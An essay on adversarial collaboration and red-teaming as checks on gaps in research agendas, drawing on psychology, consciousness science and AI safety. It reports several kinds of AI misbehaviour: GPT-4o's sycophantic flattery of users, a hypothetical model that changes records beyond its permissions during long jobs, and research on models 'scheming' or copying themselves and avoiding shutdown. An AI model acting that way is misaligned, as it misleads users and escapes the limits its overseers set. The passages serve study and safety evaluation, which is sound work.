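# Adversarial collaboration and rival research programs as checks on what a research agenda leaves out

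## Verified answers and unasked questions

A research agenda is the set of questions that a team or field has chosen to work on, in order of priority. Companies, charities, university departments and whole sciences have one, even if nobody has written it down. Researchers have long-established ways of checking the answers an agenda produces, but less settled ways of checking whether the agenda itself leaves out something important. Adversarial collaboration and competition between rival research programs are among the few arrangements that might help, because they bring in people with a reason to look for what others have overlooked.

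Four such arrangements matter here. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design one study together and settle their predictions, and how to interpret them, before the data come in. A neutral arbiter may decide disputes between them. Competing teams work separately, each within its own research program, a line of work that rests on core assumptions its members do not test. A red-team review asks people to find how a piece of work or an agenda could be wrong or incomplete. The charity evaluator GiveWell has red-teamed its own research, and its *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2026) defines the practice as "deliberately challenging our research to find ways we could be wrong". Lastly, an organisation can pay outside critics to find what it missed, for example through a prize contest.

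### Five confirmed answers and a sixth question

Suppose a laboratory has built an AI model that does office work on a computer and must decide whether to release it. The safety team tests five questions: whether the model refuses to help build a weapon, keeps private information from its training data confidential, follows its rules when a user tries to trick it, admits when it does not know something, and treats customers alike whatever their names suggest about them. All five answers are reassuring. A second team repeats the tests and gets the same results, so the laboratory releases the model.

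Customers then give the model jobs that last for days. After about thirty hours, it loses track of which records it may change and starts changing others. Every test had used sessions of a few minutes. Nobody had asked whether the model keeps to its permissions over a long job, and the answer to that sixth question would have stopped the release.

Verification means checking that a given result is correct, by proof, replication or test. The second team did this properly, and all five results were correct, but it had no result to check for the sixth question. The laboratory lacked coverage, which is how far an agenda includes the questions whose answers would change the conclusion or decision at stake. Coverage therefore depends on the decision. If the laboratory had planned to offer the model only for brief chats, the same five questions might have been enough. Asking more questions does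 not necessarily improve coverage, since fifty more short tests would have left the laboratory just as ignorant about long jobs.

Here, a gap is a question that matters to the conclusion and that nobody is working on. Other fields use the word more loosely. In health research, the protocol *Key stakeholders' perspectives and experiences with defining, identifying and displaying gaps* starts from a definition of a gap as any topic where missing or insufficient information limits the ability to reach a conclusion, and it cites a review that found twelve different definitions. On the looser definition, a question can be a gap even while fifty teams are studying it, if their studies are too small to settle it. More work on the existing agenda would fix that kind of gap, but the laboratory had a different kind of problem.

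Some gaps also matter more than others. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "crucial consideration" as one that would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach about how to direct our efforts, and so require a major change of direction rather than a minor adjustment. The sixth question is a crucial consideration for the laboratory's decision, but a question about whether the model gets the date format wrong would not be.

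Something close to the invented case happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then in use in ChatGPT. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The standard evaluations of behaviour had generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the rollout on 25 April, began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and called the launch the wrong decision.

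The parallel fails in one respect, because people at OpenAI had already thought of the question. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. But the launch did not depend on any test for sycophancy.

### Three kinds of gap

The hypothetical laboratory could have left out the sixth question for several reasons. Perhaps no one thought of it, or perhaps it was eleventh on a planning document and the team ran out of time. Or perhaps an engineer left the model running overnight, saw what it did, and decided it was unwise to mention this a week before launch. The harm to customers is the same in each case, but the remedies are very different.

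Scholars of agnotology, the study of ignorance, make comparable distinctions. In the summary given by *Ecology’s inattention to the city*, ignorance may be unconscious or intentional, passive or active. For judging a check on an agenda, it is more useful to ask who already knows of the question and what they have done about it.

Questions that nobody has thought of are the hardest to study, because people can learn that one existed only when somebody asks it. They usually go unasked because of an assumption so widespread that people no longer notice making it. The laboratory's testers all assumed that a session lasts a few minutes. If asked to think harder about their five questions, they might have added two more about short sessions. Somebody who did not share the assumption, such as a customer with a three-day job in mind, would have been more likely to ask about long sessions.

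Questions that people know about but give low priority are a different matter, because someone could already list them. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) separates mistakes that GiveWell should have caught from issues that it knew about and deprioritized. Giving a question low priority is not a fault in itself, since every team has more questions than it has time to answer. A low-priority question becomes a gap only when its answer would change the decision. The people who ranked it low must have doubted that it would, if they considered this at all. They may also have ranked it by another standard, such as how easily they could measure the answer or whether anyone would pay for the work.

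Sometimes the people who know of the question are outside the field. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2009) applies its title to areas of research that go unfunded, unfinished or ignored, although social movements and civil society organisations often identify them as worth more study. In such cases, finding the gap may take little more than listening to those groups, but getting researchers and funders to act on it is harder.

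Insiders also see some questions that they do not raise. The best evidence on how this happens comes from a political dispute over American health research. In July 2003 a member of Congress proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal funder of medical research. Four of them supported studies of sexual behaviour. The proposal failed by two votes. That autumn a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, which a conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

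For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers whose grants had come under attack and in 2006 surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of these, 51% had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of their applications. The survey also found that 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them because they or their administrators thought the work politically hopeless, and 7% had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive. One researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health within heterosexual marriage. Researchers avoided topics including condom use, abortion, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health of adolescents. About a tenth, however, said they were proud to be on the list.

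These are self-reports from the half of the researchers who answered, all of whom had been targets, so the percentages don't measure how common such silence is in science at large. They do show that it can arise without any order from above and be nearly invisible from outside. Anyone who looked for cancelled grants would have found none, and the cleaned-up titles made the silence even harder for an outside reader to see. One respondent said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

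This sort of silence may occur in companies too, though the evidence is weaker. A former engineering director at Meta told jurors in August 2026 that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13, according to Ortutay's *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, but this is one witness's allegation. A related problem is research that people carry out but do not publish. Unnamed insiders suggested to WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on job losses and other economic harms, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. In such a case, the company's research agenda may have no gap, but outsiders may still lack findings they need for their own decisions.

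### What a check might achieve

A check on an agenda might do any of three things, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The least demanding is to raise a missing question, which requires somebody to state it clearly enough for the people in charge to consider it. The testers at OpenAI did part of this. They conveyed that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, but their unease was about tone and style, and nobody turned it into a question about sycophancy that a test could answer.

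A check might also get the question worked on. That takes money, staff or a change in the rules, and usually the agreement of whoever set the priorities. If people already know about a question, only this step helps, since another reminder adds nothing. It is also fairly easy to observe. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, GiveWell scores itself out of ten on each issue. It gave itself five on one of them, other ways of getting people to use effective health programs, because its work had been limited.

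Most ambitiously, a check might show that no important question is left. This is what a decision-maker would most like to hear, and it is a far stronger claim than the other two, because it covers questions that no one has put into words. A search that finds nothing does count for something. How much depends on how likely the search was to find a gap if there was one. Say that the invented laboratory thinks it an even bet that a decisive question is missing, and that it calls in reviewers who would find such a question six times out of ten. They find nothing. The chance that a decisive question is still missing is then

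(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29,

so it has fallen from 50% to about 29%. Now suppose that the reviewers learned their trade in the same place as the safety team and also think only of short sessions. If the missing question is the one about long jobs, they had no chance of finding it, and their empty-handed return should leave the laboratory's estimate where it was. In practice nobody knows the figure of six in ten, and the reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to it. GiveWell, after its review of four charities with a team of about five people for two weeks on each, thought it likely that it had still missed some issues.

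### Why the problem arises in AI alignment

AI systems now do some of the research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents proposed and ran their own experiments on a single problem. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and noted that most alignment problems are much less neat. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and includes a warning that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

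There is a good argument that dividing the labour like this should improve coverage. Anthropic points out that an hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgment. If AI agents take over the well-specified problems, people have more time to think about what else needs studying.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, examine the use of AI agents for alignment research. They assume for the sake of argument that no agent is trying to sabotage the research. They describe its purpose as an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Some of the tasks involved are crisp, in that experts can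 tell whether a proof is valid or a piece of code runs. Others are fuzzy, with no clear standard of success, and human judgment is systematically flawed on some of them. Bowkis and colleagues include among these flawed judgments the steering of a body of research, including deciding whether it is "sufficiently broad". If they are right, people could check each result that AI agents produce and still be unable to tell whether the agents had studied the right things.

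An example from Bowkis and colleagues shows how correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Ten papers each offer evidence that the next AI system is not scheming. Treated as independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is false, the evidence from all ten fails. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as a problem of correlated uncertainty. It is often also a gap in the research agenda, because nobody may be asking whether the theory holds.

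Other sciences recover from such mistakes as research continues. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium, the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. OpenAI recovered within days because users' reactions exposed the missing test and the company could restore the old version. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on recovering this way, because releasing a dangerous system could be catastrophic before anybody learned what the tests had left out.

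They also doubt that the present division of labour will last. Early on, people set the targets and the broad directions. Later, AI agents would propose the directions, invent the measures of success and assemble more and more of the safety assessment, while people evaluated the results, much as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant. People would then no longer spend the time that automation saves on choosing the questions. The paper offers no measurements to support this argument. It only proposes experiments that could test it, such as giving AI agents the notes of a finished research project and comparing how they continue it with what the human researchers did.

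## Adversarial collaboration: opposing camps design one study

Scientists who disagree usually publish critiques and replies while each side runs its own experiments. An adversarial collaboration replaces this exchange with a single joint study. The method's inventors wanted to settle disputes, so any improvement in what a research agenda covers is a by-product.

### Where the method came from

The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether it matters that people help set their own goals, and their separate experiments had given very different results. In 1988, they and Edwin Locke published a set of experiments that Latham and Erez had designed together. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, describe this as apparently the first explicit collaboration of its kind.

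The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to the idea separately. His lecture for the website Edge, *Adversarial Collaboration*, traces it to experiments he ran some forty years earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman would design a study, get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his view and the result went against him, he did the same.

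People find it much easier to explain an unwelcome result after they have seen it, which Kahneman called the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, they reason forward from their theory, and to reach that result they would need an extra assumption that is hard to think of. Once they know the result, they can work backwards to a slightly altered theory. They then feel that their only mistake was to accept the test as fair.

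Kahneman later drew up a protocol, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published a revised version and a worked example in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They presented the method as new. After Locke told them it was not, they acknowledged the 1988 paper and apologised to its authors in an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later.

### The procedure

An adversarial collaboration needs a dispute that both sides recognise and that evidence could help settle. Mellers and colleagues suggest that scholars propose a collaboration whenever they are tempted to write a critique of a recent paper or run an experiment to refute it. If their theories differ greatly, or their laboratories work in very different ways, the opponents ask a colleague they both trust to arbitrate. The arbiter coordinates the work, rules on disagreements and collects the data.

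The opponents then agree on the details of a first study, including whom to test and what to ask them. If one side doubts the other's unpublished results, the study should include a replication on terms that both accept. Each side also tries to name results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says in advance how it would interpret results that go against its theory. The arbiter records all this in case anyone later misremembers what they promised. Kahneman says a lot of note-taking is necessary.

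Both sides accept before they start that the first study will be inconclusive. After seeing its results, each may propose one more experiment, which lets them test some of the new explanations people come up with when they dislike a result. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side alone if the other stops cooperating. Everyone works to deadlines because delay is likely to cause conflict.

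The final paper lists all of them as authors. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that everybody accepts. If important disagreements remain, each side adds its own discussion, within a length the arbiter sets.

### Linda the bank teller

The dispute in the 2001 paper was about a well-known puzzle. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? In experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people chose the second. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The probability that two things are both true can never exceed the probability that one of them is true. Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect. Tversky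 and Kahneman attributed it to the "representativeness heuristic", by which people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group instead of how probable each description is.

Other psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that such errors shrink or disappear when people think about frequencies, such as how many women out of 200 fit a description. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 with an experiment in which separate groups judged each description. The effect persisted, even with frequencies. Ralph Hertwig, who had worked with Gigerenzer, blamed the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, and participants might have read "bank tellers and active feminists" in the same way. In his own experiment in Munich, people estimated on average that 132 out of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and that 337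 were "bank tellers and active feminists". With the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125.

Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that it had misled his participants. He also thought that "who are" gave people a strong hint. Hertwig therefore suggested a third wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. Both expected "who are" to remove the effect. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

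Each participant read about Linda and estimated how many out of 100 people like her fitted one description. Each also read about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, and estimated how many people like him were, for example, artists or Republicans. In the first experiment, with about 108 students in each group, participants also judged an unrelated "filler" category, which for Linda was high school teachers. This table gives the average estimates for Linda in all three experiments. An asterisk marks a conjunction effect, an estimate significantly higher than the one for bank tellers.

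| Description of Linda | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no fillers | Experiment 3: five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, with "and" | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Both, with "and are" | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Both, with "who are" | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, the conjunction effect appeared for "and are", as Kahneman had predicted, but also for "who are", where both men had expected none. It did not appear for James with any wording. Hertwig suspected the fillers, so he removed them in his extra experiment. The effect then disappeared for both "and are" and "who are", as he had originally predicted, and survived only for "and". Kahneman wrote that this completely surprised him. In his own extra experiment, he gave participants five fillers and asked them to rank all the categories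 before estimating any numbers. The effect returned for "and are", for James as well as Linda.

So the result depended heavily on whether participants judged the description alone or alongside others, which had played no part in the original dispute. Hertwig had published a similar idea about fillers in 1998, but neither side's predictions took it into account. Both sides now agreed that fillers lead people to compare categories, but they disagreed about what happens next. Hertwig pointed out that the fillers in the third experiment had lowered the estimates for bank tellers while leaving those for the combined description almost unchanged, and concluded that a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing different fillers. Kahneman thought that comparison encourages people to picture a typical feminist bank teller, whereas a single item makes them analyse the wording.

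They also never settled the original question. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out the ambiguity of "and" as an explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule out a subtler role for it. The researchers had not asked participants in any of the three experiments what they took "and" to mean. In his closing remarks, Kahneman suggested doing so by having people mark their interpretation on a Venn diagram.

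Two decades later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the comparison of "and" with "and are" with 1,032 people. They found the conjunction effect for Linda but not for James, and no support for Hertwig's explanation. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classifies the result as mixed.

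### What participants report

Kahneman says that all three of his experimental collaborations ended in messy results, with wrong predictions on both sides, and that few people change their minds. To get a broader view, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) searched the literature in spring 2022 and contacted 87 people from 18 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects took part, 24 by completing a survey and the others through interviews. Three had served as arbiters and the rest as adversaries.

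Isch and colleagues asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs. Of the 29 respondents, about ten (34%) reported a change, seven (24%) reported none, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Many of the complicated answers described a theory that had become more limited or more precise, without either side having won. Nobody said that the results favoured their opponent, and five people complained that their opponent had not changed enough given the evidence.

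The results may really have been mixed, as one arbiter of several collaborations believed after seeing both sides exaggerate beforehand. People whose predictions failed may not have answered the survey. Or participants may be as good at explaining away unfavorable results as Kahneman and Treisman were. The survey cannot separate these possibilities because it relied on what people remembered and did not measure their beliefs before and after.

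Most respondents thought that their collaboration was harder than an ordinary project but produced better research, and none rated the research as worse. Conflicts were usually minor or absent, and 27 of the 29 would consider doing it again, though nine of these only in particular circumstances. However, all 29 came from projects that were published or close to publication. Isch and colleagues had identified one collaboration that broke up and whose members published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. We therefore can't tell from the survey how often these projects fail or how unpleasant the failures are. Scholars who suspect that their theory is weak may also refuse to start. If so, the method will tend to miss the disputes where it could do the most good.

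### Which gaps an opponent can find

Adversarial collaboration can change the questions researchers ask even if hardly anyone changes their mind. Kahneman thinks researchers do not realise how much they favour their own theories when they choose experiments, picking the ones they expect to work. An opponent pushes for experiments that might prove them wrong, and some of these will address questions the researchers would never have put on their own agenda.

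Respondents to a survey by Isch and colleagues described what adversarial collaboration can reveal. One team found that a decision in its own analysis had partly caused its clash with an existing model. Another respondent valued having to justify every choice because this revealed which ones would look arbitrary to somebody else. A third wrote "We should have measured this (but didn't)" and said that both sides had changed their opinion as a result. Others learned where each theory applies. One reported that the studies showed when each collaborator's intuition held. Kahneman reached a similar result without any experiment. He and the psychologist Gary Klein, an admirer of expert intuition, spent six or seven years working out when people should trust it.

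Most of these discoveries are gaps that only one side could see, or that both could see once they had to agree on a design. The method works less well when both sides agree on what matters. Kahneman and Hertwig both assumed that short sketches of invented people are a good way to study how people reason about probability. They may be right, but no result from their three experiments could have shown otherwise. Suppose that two factions in the invented AI laboratory disagreed about whether the model keeps private information confidential. An adversarial collaboration might give them an excellent test, but they would probably run it in sessions of a few minutes too, unless somebody suspected that session length mattered.

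The fillers in the Linda experiments are a partial exception. Neither man had come to argue about them, but they became central because the first results surprised both sides and the protocol gave each a further experiment. So an undisputed question can enter a collaboration, but only if the study happens to include something related to it, such as James, whose odd results made the two men suspicious of the fillers. If every test the two laboratory factions run lasts five minutes, no anomaly will draw their attention to long sessions.

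Joint design can also steer a study away from questions that matter. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, members of a collaboration on theories of consciousness say it is hard to find tests for which every theory makes a prediction, and warn that the search can lead to compromises that concern only a peripheral prediction. A question that is central to one theory but meaningless to its rival is hard to study this way, even if the answer would be important.

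### Objections to a theory

McQueen and Müller have tried to extend the method to disputes that experiments cannot easily settle, such as those in philosophy. They propose replacing the symmetrical camps with an advocate, who defends a theory, and a critic, who attacks it. The two can add a neutral mediator if they want one.

The critic and the advocate begin by identifying the theory's weak points and agreeing on what would count as an adequate answer to the critic's concerns. The critic then states the strongest version of the theory in his or her own words and practises defending it, while the advocate checks for mistakes. Only then does the critic develop objections, and the advocate checks that they do not rest on a misunderstanding. The advocate answers using only ideas that defenders of the theory have already published. They repeat the cycle of objection and answer until one of them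 gives way. Either the critic concedes that the theory can meet an objection without revision, but only with a new and non-obvious argument, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas. If the advocate can answer everything with familiar arguments, the collaboration has not yet succeeded and has nothing to publish.

This last rule matters for coverage because it requires the collaborators to produce something that the existing literature lacks, whereas two people can run an experimental collaboration properly and learn nothing outside their original dispute. Defending the theory may help, because McQueen and Müller expect a critic who explains it to others to discover new objections. They say that some objections may expose "genuine gaps", meaning problems that the theory cannot handle as it stands. Such a problem may also be a gap in the research agenda.

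They developed the template from two of their own projects, in which they swapped roles. In one, McQueen defended a proposal that consciousness collapses quantum states, making a system settle into one definite state. Müller questioned whether experiments could still test the proposal in practice. With Ian Durham as mediator, they worked through a minimal example and found that the theory would need a surprisingly large number of extra terms for the speed of collapse to reflect differences in the quality of experience. This question seems to have become pressing because a critic insisted on the details. In the other project, Müller defended a theory of his own against McQueen's objections. Two projects, judged by the people who ran them, are weak evidence that the procedure would work for others.

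The template only partly removes the original limit. The critic can raise questions the advocate had never considered, so the two sides need not recognise every point of dispute at the start. But the process still centres on one theory, and the advocate judges whether each objection is relevant. If the theory's worst flaw is that it answers the wrong question, the advocate might sincerely rule that objection out as irrelevant.

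One way round this would be to choose a different target, since McQueen and Müller allow the "theory" to be a policy proposal or any other contested claim. The laboratory could use the claim that its five tests are enough to justify releasing the model. A natural objection would be that the tests leave out a sixth question, and the advocate could hardly dismiss that as off the subject. McQueen and Müller's own projects did not involve a claim of this sort.

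### Searching for questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to searching directly for missing questions. In a 2022 tournament, it had asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", generalists skilled at prediction, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the two groups had not properly engaged with each other's arguments.

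Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the follow-up in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute released with a summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants, 11 worried about AI and 11 sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute found the worried participants largely through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from people in the effective altruism movement. The study measured disagreement by the probability participants gave that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years.

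Participants read background material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The main task was to find "cruxes", short-term questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of them into precise questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

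To rank the questions, the researchers needed a measure of how much each one mattered. They asked participants how likely a "yes" was and what they would then believe about the risk of catastrophe, and calculated from this what a "no" would imply. Suppose somebody puts the risk at 25%. She thinks that a certain question has a 20% chance of a "yes", which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. A "no" must then raise it to 29.7%, since

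0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

The expected size of such changes is the question's "value of information" for that person. If she would believe the same thing whatever the answer, the value is zero. A related measure, the "value of discrimination", is how much the answer is expected to bring two people's estimates together or push them apart.

This is close to a measure of coverage, since it scores a question by how much its answer would change the conclusion. It also lets the collaboration go beyond questions already in dispute, where such projects usually start. The two groups disagreed about the final probability, but they could propose questions they had never argued about, and a question could score highly even if they agreed on the likely answer.

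The search had mixed results. One of the best questions was whether the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Over the eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Several participants attributed their changes to events outside the project, which took place soon after the release of GPT-4.

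In the exercise, near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were not strong cruxes, though people often discuss them. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about AI alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' best questions were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A research agenda written by either group alone would probably have omitted much of what the other needed to know. Both groups also found it highly informative to learn whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible if the peers are well informed, but it offers little guidance on what to study.

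One of the most revealing questions came from a participant's suggestion rather than the search for cruxes. The researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The groups nearly agreed, with a median probability of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried. Much of the apparent dispute over whether AI would do great harm was about when it would happen, which the question about 2100 did not show.

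Ranking questions by the expected change in belief gives little weight to those with a very unlikely but decisive answer. Rosenberg and colleagues call such questions "red flags" and deliberately did not look for them. The measure also limits how much a sceptic can expect to move. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Most of the 250 ideas never received a forecast, so the researchers may have dropped a valuable question in their first selection.

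People may also interpret the same answer differently. If an AI system resisted being shut down, a worried participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a trivial case that met the wording of the question. Mellers and colleagues' protocol records interpretations in advance to deal with this, which is manageable for one experiment but laborious for dozens of forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to find the best questions. They published calculators for both of their measures and invited readers to suggest better questions.

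## The adversarial test of two theories of consciousness

One of the most ambitious adversarial collaborations so far concerns consciousness, the subjective side of seeing a rainbow or feeling pain. Neuroscientists have many theories of how brain activity gives rise to it, and the supporters of each have mostly run their own tests. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of two of these theories and researchers who favoured neither. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results.

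### The theories and their predictions

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that the brain handles a great deal of information without awareness. Information becomes conscious when a network of regions suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this network. Proponents call the sudden amplification "ignition".

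Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) starts from the features of experience and works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. IIT holds that a network is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. A quantity called phi measures this. Tononi and his colleagues expect the part of the human brain with the most phi to lie mainly towards the back, and think people could be conscious without the prefrontal cortex.

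Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the core of either theory is difficult to test directly. The collaborators therefore tested what each camp claims about where and when the relevant brain activity happens. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* before the main results came out. The plan rests on three questions.

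| Question | Workspace theory | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must hold some of it | Mostly at the back, and prefrontal activity adds nothing |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture |
| Which areas act together? | Areas specialised for faces or objects link briefly with the prefrontal cortex | The same specialised areas stay in step with early visual areas |

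The consortium tested 256 people. It scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to show where brain activity occurs. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields and shows more precisely when activity occurs. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

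Participants saw clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for half a second, one second or a second and a half, and faced forwards, left or right. They pressed a button when they saw one of two targets, such as a particular face. The targets changed, so the same kind of picture was relevant to the task at some times and not at others. This helped the researchers separate the brain activity for seeing a picture from the brain activity for doing the task.

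The proponents of both theories approved the design, the predictions and the rules for passing or failing. Neutral teams were to collect and analyse the data. They developed their methods on a third of the fMRI and MEG data and tested the theories on the rest. The separation between proponents and neutral teams was not quite complete, because ARC-COGITATE, the consortium's website, lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as a leader of the Wisconsin site that recorded from patients.

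### What the researchers found

To find out which brain areas held information about a picture, the researchers trained a computer program to predict from brain activity what a person was looking at. With electrode recordings from the back of the brain, the program distinguished faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy. With prefrontal recordings, its accuracy was about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, so this part of the test was consistent with both theories.

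The results for the direction a face was pointing fit workspace theory less well. The program could identify the direction from activity in the back of the brain, but not from prefrontal activity in the electrode or fMRI data. With prefrontal MEG data it was right 35% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the signal may have leaked from other regions. Adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back didn't improve its accuracy. IIT's proponents had predicted this, but workspace theorists could have too, since they think the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information that other areas already hold.

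The clearest failure came on the second question, where none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both of the bursts that workspace theory requires. The same analysis found a two-burst pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method was probably not too weak to detect one. An unplanned analysis found one prefrontal electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than predicted.

IIT passed this test under the agreed rules, though the evidence was limited. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain showed activity that tracked how long a picture was in view. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, even when the face stayed in view for 1.5 seconds.

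On the third question, the planned measure of synchrony supported neither theory. The early visual areas and the specialised areas did synchronise, but only briefly and at lower frequencies than IIT's proponents had predicted. The researchers then tried an unplanned measure, based on whether signal strength in different areas rises and falls together. It showed brief links with the prefrontal cortex, as workspace theorists expected, but no sustained links of the kind IIT requires. However, only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

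The consortium declined to name a winner. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that a theory can survive a failed prediction by changing its details, but that a long run of failures counts against it.

### How the two camps read the results

Each camp wrote a commentary for the supplement to the 2025 paper. Boly, Tononi and Christof Koch wrote that the results supported IIT's claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They suggested that the consortium might have failed to detect the missing synchrony because it had too few electrodes or because the synchrony occurs at other frequencies. They also complained that the consortium had loosened the rule for choosing which electrodes to analyse. The consortium lists this among its departures from the plan and says it had too few electrodes to apply the original rule.

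Dehaene emphasised the first prefrontal burst, which appeared even when the picture had nothing to do with the task. He argued that IIT had an easier test, because any physiologist would expect visual areas to respond while a picture is in view. They do so even under anaesthesia. He suggested that the second burst was missing because participants may have noticed each picture and then thought about something else, so they were never conscious of it disappearing.

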